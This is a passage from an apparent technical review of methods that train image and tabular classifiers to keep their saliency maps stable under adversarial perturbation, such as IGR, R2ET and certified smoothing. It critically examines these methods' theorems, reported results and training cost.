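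The gains in τ were much larger on MNIST, but ties make those values harder to interpret. Most MNIST pixels are black, and IG with a black baseline gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero. If 80% of pixels score zero, 64% of the pairs are tied in the clean map, and τ as defined earlier could not exceed 0.36. The reported 0.73 presumably comes from a version of τ that corrects for ties.

AAT made maps nearly as stable as AdvAAT on most of the datasets, even though its adversarial accuracy was at or near zero on every dataset except GTSRB. A network can therefore have stable maps but very fragile predictions. However, the attack stops when the predicted class changes, so it may have ended early on some AAT networks. The same would be true of networks with standard training, whose maps were still unstable.

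Ivankay and colleagues also trained MNIST networks from seven weight initializations and attacked their plain gradient maps. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.3% and 99.2%, but τ ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 after min-max training and from 0.18 to 0.28 after AAT. Of the two methods, min-max training produced both the most and the least stable networks. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence unless the runs are repeated from different initializations.

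### IGR and its borrowed perturbations

Wang and Kong's integrated gradients regularizer (IGR) is an extra term for an existing adversarial loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\tilde x,y;\theta)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big)\Big].$$

The perturbed image $\tilde x$ comes from the search that $L$ already performs. Training replaces the integral in IG with a sum over $m$ points between a black image and the input:

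$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x)=x_i\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\big(\tfrac km x\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One training step then runs as follows.

1. Run the inner search of $L$ to find $\tilde x$.
2. Compute $L$ at $\tilde x$.
3. Scale the clean image to $1/m,\,2/m,\,\dots,\,1$ times its pixel values and compute the gradient of the true class score at each of these points. Average the gradients and multiply each entry by the corresponding pixel of the clean image.
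4. Do the same for $\tilde x$.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of the two maps, multiply one minus this value by $\lambda$, and add the result to $L$.
6. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, which means differentiating through all $2m$ gradients, and update the weights.

The finite sum can be inaccurate without affecting the loss. For the two-feature model $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$ at $(1.0,\,1.1)$, the exact map is $(1.00,\,1.21)$, while the sum with $m=10$ gives $(1.10,\,1.33)$. Both entries are 10% too large, so the map's direction is still correct. In a real network, the errors can differ between features.

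IGR does not search separately for the image with the most different map, but it is still a min-max method because $L$ needs an inner maximization for the prediction. Wang and Kong present the search on the map as the ideal choice but skip it to save time. Without it, the remaining inner maximization also needs no second derivatives.

The drawback is that the image that most harms the prediction may not harm the map. In the two-feature model, a search that lowers the class score by moving each feature by up to 0.1 goes from $(1.0,\,1.1)$ to $(0.9,\,1.0)$. The map there is $(0.81,\,1.00)$, which has the same order as the clean map, and one minus the cosine is only 0.00005. An attribution attack would instead move to $(1.1,\,1.0)$, which flips the order and raises one minus the cosine to 0.018. IGR would train on the first image and not on this one.

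### The geometric argument

Wang and Kong justify combining the two terms by treating an IG map as a vector. The angle between the clean and perturbed vectors determines how stable the map is, according to their theorem about cosine similarity and τ. By completeness, the entries of the map add up to the class score if a black image scores zero. If no entry is negative, the vector's length can't exceed that sum. Lengthening the vector therefore raises the minimum possible score, but not necessarily the score itself.

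Suppose the clean map is $(4,3)$, with a score of 7.

| Perturbed map | Distance from clean map | Cosine | Score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 3.6) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 8.4 | Same |
| (3.4, 3.8) | 1.0 | 0.98 | 7.2 | Reversed |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.7 | Same |

A distance penalty is the same for the first two maps, although only one of them preserves the order. Ordinary adversarial training would penalize neither, since neither lowers the score. A cosine penalty alone would not penalize the third map, although the class score has fallen by 90%. Wang and Kong conclude that a network needs an adversarial loss to keep the score high and a cosine term to keep the direction stable. AAT provides some evidence for the third case, because its correlation term is also unaffected by length, and networks trained with it had stable maps but fragile predictions.

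Length is less closely linked to score than angle is to stability. For a non-negative CIFAR-10 map, the score can be one to 55 times the length, depending on how many pixels share the importance. With signed entries, the link disappears. For example, the map $(5,\,-4.9)$ has a length of 7 but a score of 0.1. This argument also leaves out the scores of the other classes, which affect the predicted class.

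### Activation consistency

Wang and Kong report that ReLU units in networks trained with IGR are more often in the same state, on or off, for the clean and perturbed images. They explain this with a network with one layer of ReLU units, $f(x)=u^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x)+c$. The weights in $W$ and $u$ are independent draws from zero-mean normal distributions, and the pixels within each image have nearly equal values.

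Under these assumptions, the IG map is easy to write down. The units have no biases, so darkening the image toward black doesn't switch any of them, and the gradient is the same along the whole path. IG is therefore the image multiplied by its gradient, and for a nearly uniform image this multiplication barely changes the direction. The gradient is a sum with one random vector for each active unit. Vectors from different units are nearly uncorrelated, so the dot product of two gradients mostly reflects the units that are active at both images. If $A$ is the event that a unit is active at the clean image and $B$ the event that it is active at the perturbed one, then

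$$\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big)\approx\frac{P(A\cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}}.$$

The right side equals 1 when the same units are active for both images. Wang and Kong infer that raising the cosine encourages the network to activate the same units for both images.

However, the formula describes a random network before training, so it can't explain what IGR does to a trained one. With normally distributed weights and no biases, each unit is active with probability one half, and the right side equals $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two images in radians. This value doesn't depend on the network, so training can't change it. For the typical CIFAR-10 image from the discussion of ART, whose direction can shift by about 0.06 radians, it is at least 0.98.

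A simpler argument requires none of these assumptions. A ReLU network's gradient changes only when units switch on or off, so keeping the same units active is sufficient for a stable gradient map. It is not necessary, because several units can switch without changing the gradient's direction much.

### How much IGR added

Wang and Kong added IGR to three adversarial losses: plain min-max training, TRADES, and MART. TRADES also penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed images, and MART gives this penalty more weight when the network assigns the true class a low probability. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers for 90 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs.

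They attacked the maps with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives top-k intersection and τ.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2%, 0.096 | 42.8%, 0.188 | 46.7%, 0.166 |
| IG-NORM | 36.1%, 0.156 | 51.8%, 0.345 | 74.5%, 0.581 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.5%, 0.224 | 57.3%, 0.410 | 78.7%, 0.690 |
| AdvAAT | 51.7%, 0.379 | 73.6%, 0.581 | 72.1%, 0.548 |
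| Min-max | 34.4%, 0.185 | 32.0%, 0.152 | 72.2%, 0.558 |
| Min-max + IGR | 33.4%, 0.158 | 53.4%, 0.375 | 73.4%, 0.578 |
| TRADES | 36.4%, 0.213 | 57.0%, 0.258 | 78.3%, 0.690 |
| TRADES + AdvAAT | 52.0%, 0.432 | 79.2%, 0.579 | 71.3%, 0.524 |
| TRADES + IGR | 56.1%, 0.454 | 80.6%, 0.657 | 80.3%, 0.694 |
| MART | 32.5%, 0.126 | 58.6%, 0.426 | 76.1%, 0.619 |
| MART + IGR | 37.3%, 0.185 | 58.0%, 0.432 | 76.6%, 0.633 |

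TRADES with IGR has the best scores on all three datasets, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is tiny. There, TRADES alone was already level with IG-SUM-NORM, and adding IGR raised top-k intersection by 2 points and τ by 0.004. Switching from plain min-max training to TRADES, without any map term, raised them by 6 points and 0.13. The table doesn't show the spread across runs, and given how much initialization mattered in Ivankay and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.004 could easily be noise.

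The gains are much larger on Fashion-MNIST, where IGR raised TRADES from 57% to 81% and from 0.26 to 0.66. Adding the AdvAAT term to TRADES achieved nearly the same top-k intersection, so most of that gain seems to come from comparing the two maps at all rather than from using cosine similarity instead of Pearson correlation. On CIFAR-10, however, the AdvAAT term made TRADES less stable. The table has no comparison of the two measures on the same perturbed images, which a proper test would require.

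IGR did not help in every case. On MNIST, it made plain min-max training slightly worse on both measures, and on Fashion-MNIST it slightly lowered MART's top-k intersection. Wang and Kong still conclude that IGR improves adversarial training methods.

AdvAAT scored far lower here than in Ivankay and colleagues' own tests, where it reached 90% and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, probably because the attacks differed in strength. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) lists the same τ values and describes a 200-step attack, while Ivankay and colleagues used seven steps. It also sets $k=1000$ for CIFAR-10, where a map has 3,072 entries. Two unrelated maps would share about 33% of their top 1,000 entries, so the 47% for standard training is not far above chance.

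### Bounds on the worst-case change

The 2023 paper estimates how far any allowed perturbation could change a map. Let $H$ be the derivative of the map with respect to the image, which for the plain gradient map is the Hessian. If the map changes linearly near the image, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes it by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of $H$. When each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|(HH^\top)_{ij}|}$. A change of at most $T$, with $T$ no larger than the length of the map $g$, then limits the angle:

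$$\cos\big(g(x),g(x+\delta)\big)\ge\sqrt{1-T^2/\|g(x)\|^2}.$$

Real maps don't change exactly linearly. Under attacks of limited length, up to 6.2% of attacked maps fell outside the bound, depending on the network. Wang and Kong therefore measured the actual change in the most sensitive direction and enlarged the bound where necessary. No attacked map exceeded the enlarged bound, but this correction relies on measurement rather than proof.

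Their results for per-pixel attacks can also be used to check IGR. The table gives τ, the average angle between clean and attacked maps, and the average upper bound on that angle.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.213, 16.0°, 33.5° | 0.258, 13.7°, 51.6° | 0.690, 23.0°, 36.4° |
| TRADES + IGR | 0.454, 17.6°, 26.6° | 0.657, 15.1°, 44.5° | 0.694, 23.2°, 35.0° |

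IGR trains the network to reduce this angle, but the measured angle is slightly larger with IGR on all three datasets, even though τ rose. Wang and Kong take the bound, which falls as τ rises, as confirmation that cosine similarity tracks τ. The measured angles suggest that something other than a higher cosine under attack improved the ranking. The comparison is not conclusive, because the τ values match those in the 2022 paper and may come from attacks of a different size.

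Even the smaller bounds barely constrain the ranking. By the earlier formula, an angle of 35° guarantees the order of two features only if their scores differ by at least 0.85 in a map of unit length, far more than a typical gap.

### A certificate for smoothed maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, drop the linearity assumption. They average the map over random points in a ball of radius $r$ around the image and try to guarantee a minimum cosine similarity for the averaged map $h$. The method requires no retraining and works with any network whose maps have bounded length.

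They also attacked CIFAR-10 maps with perturbations limited in overall length rather than per pixel. Without averaging, the IG maps of a network trained with IGR kept 84% of their top pixels and had a τ of 0.78, compared with 68% and 0.50 for TRADES. IGR's lead was far larger than in the per-pixel tests. Averaging raised the τ of a standard network from 0.17 to 0.38 but slightly lowered that of the IGR network.

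The guarantee starts from the fact that the balls around two nearby images overlap. Only the parts that belong to one ball and not the other can change the average. If $V_U$ is the volume of those parts, $V_S$ the volume of one ball and $M$ the maximum length of the original map, then $h$ changes by at most $MV_U/V_S$. From this, Wang and Kong derive

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\ge\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

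This last step is wrong. The formula gives the cosine after a change at a right angle to the map, but a change of the same length that points partly backward can turn the map further. For a map of length 1 and a change of length 0.8, the formula gives 0.78, while the true minimum is 0.6, as the 2023 formula implies.

The function $f(x)=-|x|$ is a counterexample to the theorem. Its slope is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. The balls of radius $r$ around $-r$ and $r$ lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, so the slopes averaged over them are 1 and −1, and their cosine is −1. With $M=1$ and $V_U/V_S=2$, the theorem's lower bound on this cosine is 0.45.

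Once the possible change is as long as the map, a bound on the length of the change no longer limits the angle between the original and changed maps. This happens whenever the published formula gives a value below 0.71. The highest values in Wang and Kong's tables are 0.64 for MNIST and 0.30 for ImageNet, so none of the values in the tables is a valid guarantee. Their experiments did not reveal the problem because no cosine fell below the stated minimum in 200,000 attacks per setting, 20 on each MNIST test image.

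*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies the importance of individual pixels instead of the similarity of whole maps. It applies this method to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. A guarantee for each pixel is closer to what ranking stability requires, because a single similarity score cannot show which pixels kept their importance.

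## Losses that protect the top-ranked features directly

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness (R2ET), which trains a network to keep each of its k most important features ranked above every feature outside the top k. R2ET uses the differences between individual feature scores instead of comparing whole maps. (This group is different from the Chen and colleagues who proposed IG-NORM.)

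### Gaps and thickness

Let $I(x)$ be the saliency map, here the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and number the features from the highest score on the clean input to the lowest. The gap between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$h(x,i,j)=I_i(x)-I_j(x).$$

The gap between features $i$ and $j$ is positive as long as $i$ ranks ahead of $j$. An attack removes a feature from the top $k$ once it makes this gap negative for any pair with $i$ originally in the top $k$ and $j$ outside it.

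Pairwise ranking thickness averages the gap along the straight line from $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, and then over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of perturbed inputs:

$$\Theta(x,i,j)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x+tx',\,i,\,j\big)\,dt\right].$$

The perturbed inputs can be random or come from an attack. Top-k thickness is the average of $\Theta$ over all $k(n-k)$ pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside it, where $n$ is the number of features.

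An alternative definition replaces the gap with 1 where the original order holds and 0 where it doesn't, so the average is the share of the path that keeps that order. This has the same problem as τ, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A sigmoid would smooth the step, but Chen, Guo and colleagues warn that its derivative can vanish too, so they train on the average gap.

The average gap can be positive even when the two features swap order. For example, if the gap falls evenly from 0.2 to −0.1 along the path, the thickness is 0.05.

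Averaging over pairs can also hide a small gap at the cutoff. For the earlier map $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ with $k=2$, the four gaps across the cutoff are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Their average is 0.2, which equals the mean score of the top two features minus the mean score of the other two. The map $(0.60,\,0.20,\,0.19,\,0.01)$ has a higher average gap, 0.30, but only 0.01 separates features 2 and 3. A network can therefore increase its thickness by raising the score of a feature that is already far ahead, while the cutoff becomes easier to attack.

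### From thickness to a training loss

Measuring thickness directly would require gradients at many points on many lines for every training example. Chen, Guo and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends only on the clean input. Let $H_i$ be the derivative of score $i$ with respect to the input, which is row $i$ of the Hessian. To first order, the gap along the path is

$$h(x+t\delta,i,j)\approx h(x,i,j)+t\,\delta^\top\big(H_i(x)-H_j(x)\big).$$

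Averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 turns the factor $t$ into 1/2. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against $H_i-H_j$, so

$$\Theta(x,i,j)\gtrsim h(x,i,j)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|.$$

The paper states this as a strict inequality, but the first step is an approximation. Suppose the gap is $0.2-30s^2$ at distance $s$ from the image. Its slope at the image is zero, so the bound is 0.2 for any $\varepsilon$. But at a distance of 0.1 the gap is −0.1, and its average over that distance is 0.1, both below the bound. The inequality holds if the largest value of $\|H_i-H_j\|$ within distance $\varepsilon$ replaces the value at $x$.

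Wider gaps and lower curvature both raise the bound, and the R2ET loss rewards both:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|\Big].$$

With $\lambda_1=0$, only a Hessian penalty remains. The double sum takes little compute because it equals a weighted sum of the $n$ scores, with weight $n-k$ for each top feature and $-k$ for each other feature. One training step runs as follows.

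1. Compute the classification loss and the saliency map at the clean input.
2. Look up which features were in the top k at the preceding training iteration.
3. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
4. Compute the gradient at a slightly shifted input, and divide the length of the change by the length of the shift to estimate the Hessian norm.
5. Combine the three terms and update the weights.

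The method does not search for a damaging perturbation. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), computes the Hessian penalty using a shift that follows the signs of the gradient's entries, so the estimate covers curvature only in that direction.

Like a Hessian penalty alone, the loss depends on the scale of the map, even though scale doesn't affect the ranking. If the weighted gap term is larger than the weighted Hessian term, the network can lower their sum by scaling its gradients up, and otherwise by scaling them down.

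A variant called R2ET-mm compares the top k features only with the next k, because features far down the ranking rarely move into the top k. This concentrates training near the cutoff, but the loss sums the gaps, so a large gap can still make up for a small one.

### The no-flip guarantee

A guarantee for a single pair follows from writing the gap at the perturbed input exactly:

$$h(x+\delta,i,j)=h(x,i,j)+\int_0^1\big(H_i(x+t\delta)-H_j(x+t\delta)\big)^\top\delta\,dt.$$

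Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest value of $\|H_i-H_j\|$ anywhere the attacker can reach. The integral can't be lower than $-M_{ij}\|\delta\|$, so the pair keeps its order if

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{h(x,i,j)}{M_{ij}}.$$

If the gap is 0.2 and the Hessian difference is bounded by 4, the pair keeps its order under any perturbation shorter than 0.2/4 = 0.05, the length at which a tie first becomes possible. The safe distance for the whole top k is the smallest such ratio among all pairs with one feature in the top k and one outside it.

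In the earlier model $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the gap at $(1.0,\,1.1)$ is also 0.2. The Hessian is twice the identity matrix, so $M$ is 2.83 and the safe distance is 0.071. The nearest point where both features have the same score is exactly this far from the input, so no larger guarantee is possible.

The guarantee, which Chen, Guo and colleagues present as protection against every attack, applies to any network with a smooth enough map. R2ET does not calculate the safe distance, which would require the largest Hessian difference in a whole region. Its loss uses only an estimate at one point. The loss also sums over pairs, although the guarantee depends on the worst pair.

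A safe distance of 0.05 is also small for an image. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by 0.0009, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacks on ART allowed each value to change by up to eight steps.

### A min-max problem with a shared budget

Chen, Guo and colleagues also claim that minimizing the R2ET loss is equivalent to solving

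$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x+\delta_{ij},i,j)\Big].$$

In this problem, each pair of features has its own perturbation $\delta_{ij}$. A real attacker has to submit one image, so the same perturbation acts on every pair.

The proof gives each feature its own perturbation, which by itself would make the attacker stronger, but it also requires the lengths of these perturbations to add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker then does best by using the full length $\varepsilon$ on one feature. To first order, this lowers the sum of gaps by $\varepsilon\max_t|l_t|\,\|H_t\|$, where $l_t$ is the weight of feature $t$ in the sum. A real perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ applies in full to every feature at once and can lower the sum by $\varepsilon\,\|\sum_t l_tH_t\|$.

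In the two-feature model, these reductions are $2\varepsilon$ and $2.83\varepsilon$. If the same model had 1,024 features and $k=50$, the real perturbation could lower the sum about seven times as much as the restricted one. The equivalence therefore assumes an attacker who may be much weaker than a real one. The equivalence is also loose, because the proof produces a penalty on a single weighted row of the Hessian, while the R2ET loss penalizes the norm of the whole matrix.

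### Results under a ranking attack

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET with an attack that lowers the sum of gaps across the cutoff, the same quantity that R2ET increases. The Adult, Bank and COMPAS datasets are tables of records about people, with 28, 18 and 16 features respectively. ADHD and BP contain brain networks represented as graphs. On MNIST, ADHD and BP, the model receives two inputs and predicts whether they belong to the same class.

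The table gives top-k intersection in percent, with $k=8$ for the three tabular datasets and $k=50$ for the others. "Gaps only" means R2ET without the Hessian term.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
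| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET-mm, gaps only | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |

R2ET's clearest success was on ADHD, where it raised the intersection from 45.5% to 71.6%, 13 percentage points above the Hessian penalty alone. On Bank, the gap term kept all eight top features in place. Two random sets of eight out of 18 features would share 44% on average, so chance alone gives high scores on the tabular datasets.

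On the two image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone came within about a point of the best R2ET variant. On CIFAR-10, the full gap term alone raised the intersection only from 66.5% to 67.3%. Restricting the term to features near the cutoff raised the intersection to 77.7%, about the same as the Hessian penalty, and combining the restricted term with the penalty added only 0.3 points. This suggests that the average over all pairs is a poor training target when there are many features.

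No single R2ET variant works on every dataset. The full R2ET loss made maps on Bank less stable than standard training did, and nearly every dataset has a different best variant. Comparing the best of four variants with a single Hessian penalty gives R2ET an advantage. Even so, switching to softplus beat all four variants on COMPAS. The Hessian penalty has the highest score on BP, though Chen, Guo and colleagues discount that result because the network classified less well.

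They recommend the gap term alone for data with few features and the full loss for data with many. They explained in an earlier paper that a Hessian penalty also shrinks the gaps, which does more harm when there are few features to keep apart. The penalty did lower stability on all three tabular datasets, but these also differ from the others in data type and network, so the number of features may not be the reason.

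### Where the target ranking comes from

The loss requires specifying which features belong in the top k, and no dataset provides this. When training starts from random weights, R2ET uses the ranking from the preceding iteration, so the first target rankings come from a network that has learned almost nothing.

The gap term could fix an accidental ranking in place. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other, and a linear model gives them weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The model's predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same classification loss. If the cutoff falls between the two features, the gap term rewards the weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Training would then turn a negligible lead into a large and stable one, even though a different random start could have favored the other feature.

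Starting from a network that has already finished standard training avoids an uninformed first ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in their main tests. For the tabular datasets, they tried it in a separate experiment, training for at most ten more epochs and stopping early if the ranking moved too far from the original network's. This experiment also included a loss that trains directly on the ratio in the no-flip guarantee. The table gives top-8 intersection in percent.

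| Further training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| Hessian penalty | 92.1 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Ratio of gap to Hessian difference | 93.1 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| R2ET | 92.6 | 86.2 | 85.1 |

The gap term was at least as effective here as in training from scratch, so stable maps don't depend on adopting an early ranking. The ratio loss beat full R2ET on all three datasets, although Chen, Guo and colleagues rejected it for training from scratch because it hardly converged. The results don't show how often early rankings become fixed. Measuring that would require training from several random starts and comparing the final top features.

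### Thickness and the effort of an attack

To check that thickness reflects resistance to attack, Chen, Guo and colleagues counted how many steps the attack needed to push the first feature out of the top k. For the R2ET network on COMPAS, this number had a correlation of 0.89 with an example's thickness but only 0.06 with the Hessian norm.

The 0.89 comes from thickness measured toward inputs that an attack found. A second calculation used Gaussian noise in place of the attacked inputs. The table shows how thickness correlates with attack effort for R2ET networks. On MNIST, ADHD and BP, effort is the number of steps until top-k intersection fell below 80%.

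| Dataset | Thickness toward attacked inputs | Average thickness under Gaussian noise | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Part of the high correlation in the first column probably comes from how thickness is measured. The standard network on Adult has a reported thickness of 0.989, even though its largest gradient entries are only around 0.14. An average gap could not be that large, so the reported values are presumably the share of the path on which the order holds. Along a path toward an attacked input, this share depends on how soon the first features change places, which is nearly the same as attack effort. Noise gives a more independent test, and under noise the correlation is weak on every dataset except Adult.

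The paper also includes a theorem that gives an upper limit on the number of steps a particular attack algorithm needs before it stops. This limit rises with the range of possible gaps, but a higher upper limit doesn't necessarily mean the attack takes longer, so the theorem doesn't show that wider gaps make attacks harder.

### Soft-ranking losses

Training on a smoothed rank correlation, like the smoothed τ discussed earlier, would be more direct. The closest existing example for saliency maps is PEAR, a loss that Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. It trains a classifier so that two attribution methods, the plain gradient and IG, give similar maps for the same input. The loss combines Pearson correlation with Spearman's rank correlation, using the soft ranks of Blondel and colleagues to make Spearman's differentiable.

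Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and IG ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Without ties, this corresponds to an increase in τ from 0.74 to 0.92. Agreement between SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, rose from 56% to 79%, even though the loss included neither method. A mixture with three quarters of the weight on the rank term gave a better trade-off between agreement and accuracy than either correlation alone, although the best mixture varied by dataset.

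PEAR might make saliency maps more stable, although it never compares maps at two different inputs and Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test the maps under attack. IG averages the gradient along a path, so forcing it to match the gradient at the end of the path favors networks that are closer to linear. A linear model has the same map at every input. The networks became more linear as the weight on the agreement term increased.

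In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead use soft rankings to train a second network that produces the classifier's saliency maps, leaving the classifier unchanged. They score a map by insertion and by the reverse test, deletion, which removes the most important pixels first. To make the order differentiable, they build a table of how well each score fits each rank, add random noise, and repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until every row and column sums to one. Adding up the first $k$ rows gives a soft mask of the top $k$ features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also trains a separate network to rank features and selects the highest-ranked ones with a differentiable method.

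These masks could be adapted to protect a classifier's own maps. The dot product of the masks for a clean and a perturbed image, divided by $k$, would give a smooth version of top-k intersection. The table of scores and ranks is a practical obstacle because it would have 2.5 billion entries for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Schinagl and colleagues rank regions instead of single pixels to keep the table small. Soft ranks like those in PEAR need no such table because their computation relies on sorting.

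Chen, Guo and colleagues considered smooth top-k losses from image classification but rejected them because the bounds behind those losses require gaps between values to be at most one, and gradients can be arbitrarily large. Dividing a non-negative map by its sum would keep every gap within that limit. No one appears to have published a loss that trains a classifier to keep its soft feature ranks stable under perturbation.

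Matching the full ranking may not be the best goal for a loss meant to stabilize saliency maps. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) compares attribution methods on text and finds that tiny differences in scores can cause large changes in rank, so τ understates how well two maps agree. Much of a τ-based loss would come from the order of features with nearly equal scores. A soft version of top-k intersection would ignore most of those pairs but still penalize swaps across the cutoff between features with nearly equal scores.

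## Training time and clean accuracy compared with min-max training

Min-max training is slow because it searches for a damaging perturbation before every weight update. Local gradient alignment and R2ET skip this search, but their losses contain gradients, which take extra time to differentiate. Whether these methods save time depends on how many steps the search would take and how many gradients the loss contains.

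Min-max training also usually lowers clean accuracy, and a loss that only stabilizes saliency maps might lower it less.

### Gradient passes per training step

Counting gradient passes gives a rough comparison of training time. One pass runs an input forward and back through the network to produce one gradient. If the loss contains that gradient, differentiating through it takes about one more pass. An ordinary training step takes one pass. Min-max training with $K$ search steps takes $K$ passes to find the perturbed image and one to update the weights, or $K+1$ in total.

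Each search step in ART computes the gradients of two class scores and then differentiates through both. This takes four passes, so three search steps take 12. The update takes four more for the alignment loss and one for the classification loss, for a total of 17.

IG maps take many more passes because each map averages the gradients at $m$ points. Each search step of IG-NORM takes $2m$ passes. IGR reuses the images from an ordinary min-max search and computes maps only at the update. These two maps, one for the clean image and one for the perturbed image, take $4m$ passes in total.

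The totals below assume $K=10$ and $m=10$, except that ART uses its published three search steps. The Hessian penalty uses one random vector.

| Training | Goal of the search | Passes per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No search | $1$ | 1 |
| Min-max on the loss | High classification loss | $K+1$ | 11 |
| IG-NORM | Large attribution | $2m(K+1)+1$ | 221 |
| AdvAAT | High classification loss, poorly correlated map | $K(2m+1)+4m+1$ | 251 |
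| ART | Poor alignment with the image | $4(K+1)+1$ | 17 |
| Min-max + IGR | High classification loss | $K+4m+1$ | 51 |
| Euclidean and cosine terms | No search | $4$ | 4 |
| Hessian penalty | No search | $5$ | 5 |
| R2ET | No search | $5$ | 5 |

Training time is not directly proportional to these counts. A search step takes somewhat less compute than an update because it doesn't need derivatives with respect to the weights. A graphics card with enough memory can also process the $m$ points of an IG map at the same time.

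Because IGR reuses perturbations instead of running a ten-step search on the map itself, it takes 51 passes rather than 241. Of those 51, 40 go to the two maps, so IGR takes almost five times as many passes as the min-max training it builds on. By this count, its total is well below IG-NORM's and well above ART's, although Wang and Kong describe its computation as similar to that of earlier methods.

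### Measured time and memory

Joo and colleagues measured the time and memory that several methods use. The table gives both as multiples of the figures for ordinary training. LeNet is their name for the three-layer convolutional network on which they compared their loss with ART.

| Training | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
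| Hessian penalty | 4.25, 4.36 | 8.95, 6.62 | 13.88, 4.06 |
| ART | 31.0, 6.55 | 26.45, 6.74 | – |
| Euclidean and cosine terms | 2.75, 2.64 | 4.10, 2.65 | 4.94, 2.19 |

Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 4.10 times as long with the combined loss as with ordinary training, and more than 26 times as long with ART. The ratio for the combined loss is close to its count of four passes. Treating the clean gradient as a constant avoids a fifth pass, which is consistent with the 25% speedup that Joo and colleagues report for this shortcut. The close match between training time and pass count is partly luck, since on LeNet the same loss took only 2.75 times as long as ordinary training.

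ART took longer than expected from 17 passes. That count assumes three search steps, but the main text of the paper does not give the number used in the timed version. Five steps would bring the count to 25.

Training with the Hessian penalty avoids a search, but it still took about nine times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 times as long on ImageNet-100. One likely reason is that it requires third derivatives. The penalty contains a second derivative with respect to the image, and the update differentiates it once more with respect to the weights.

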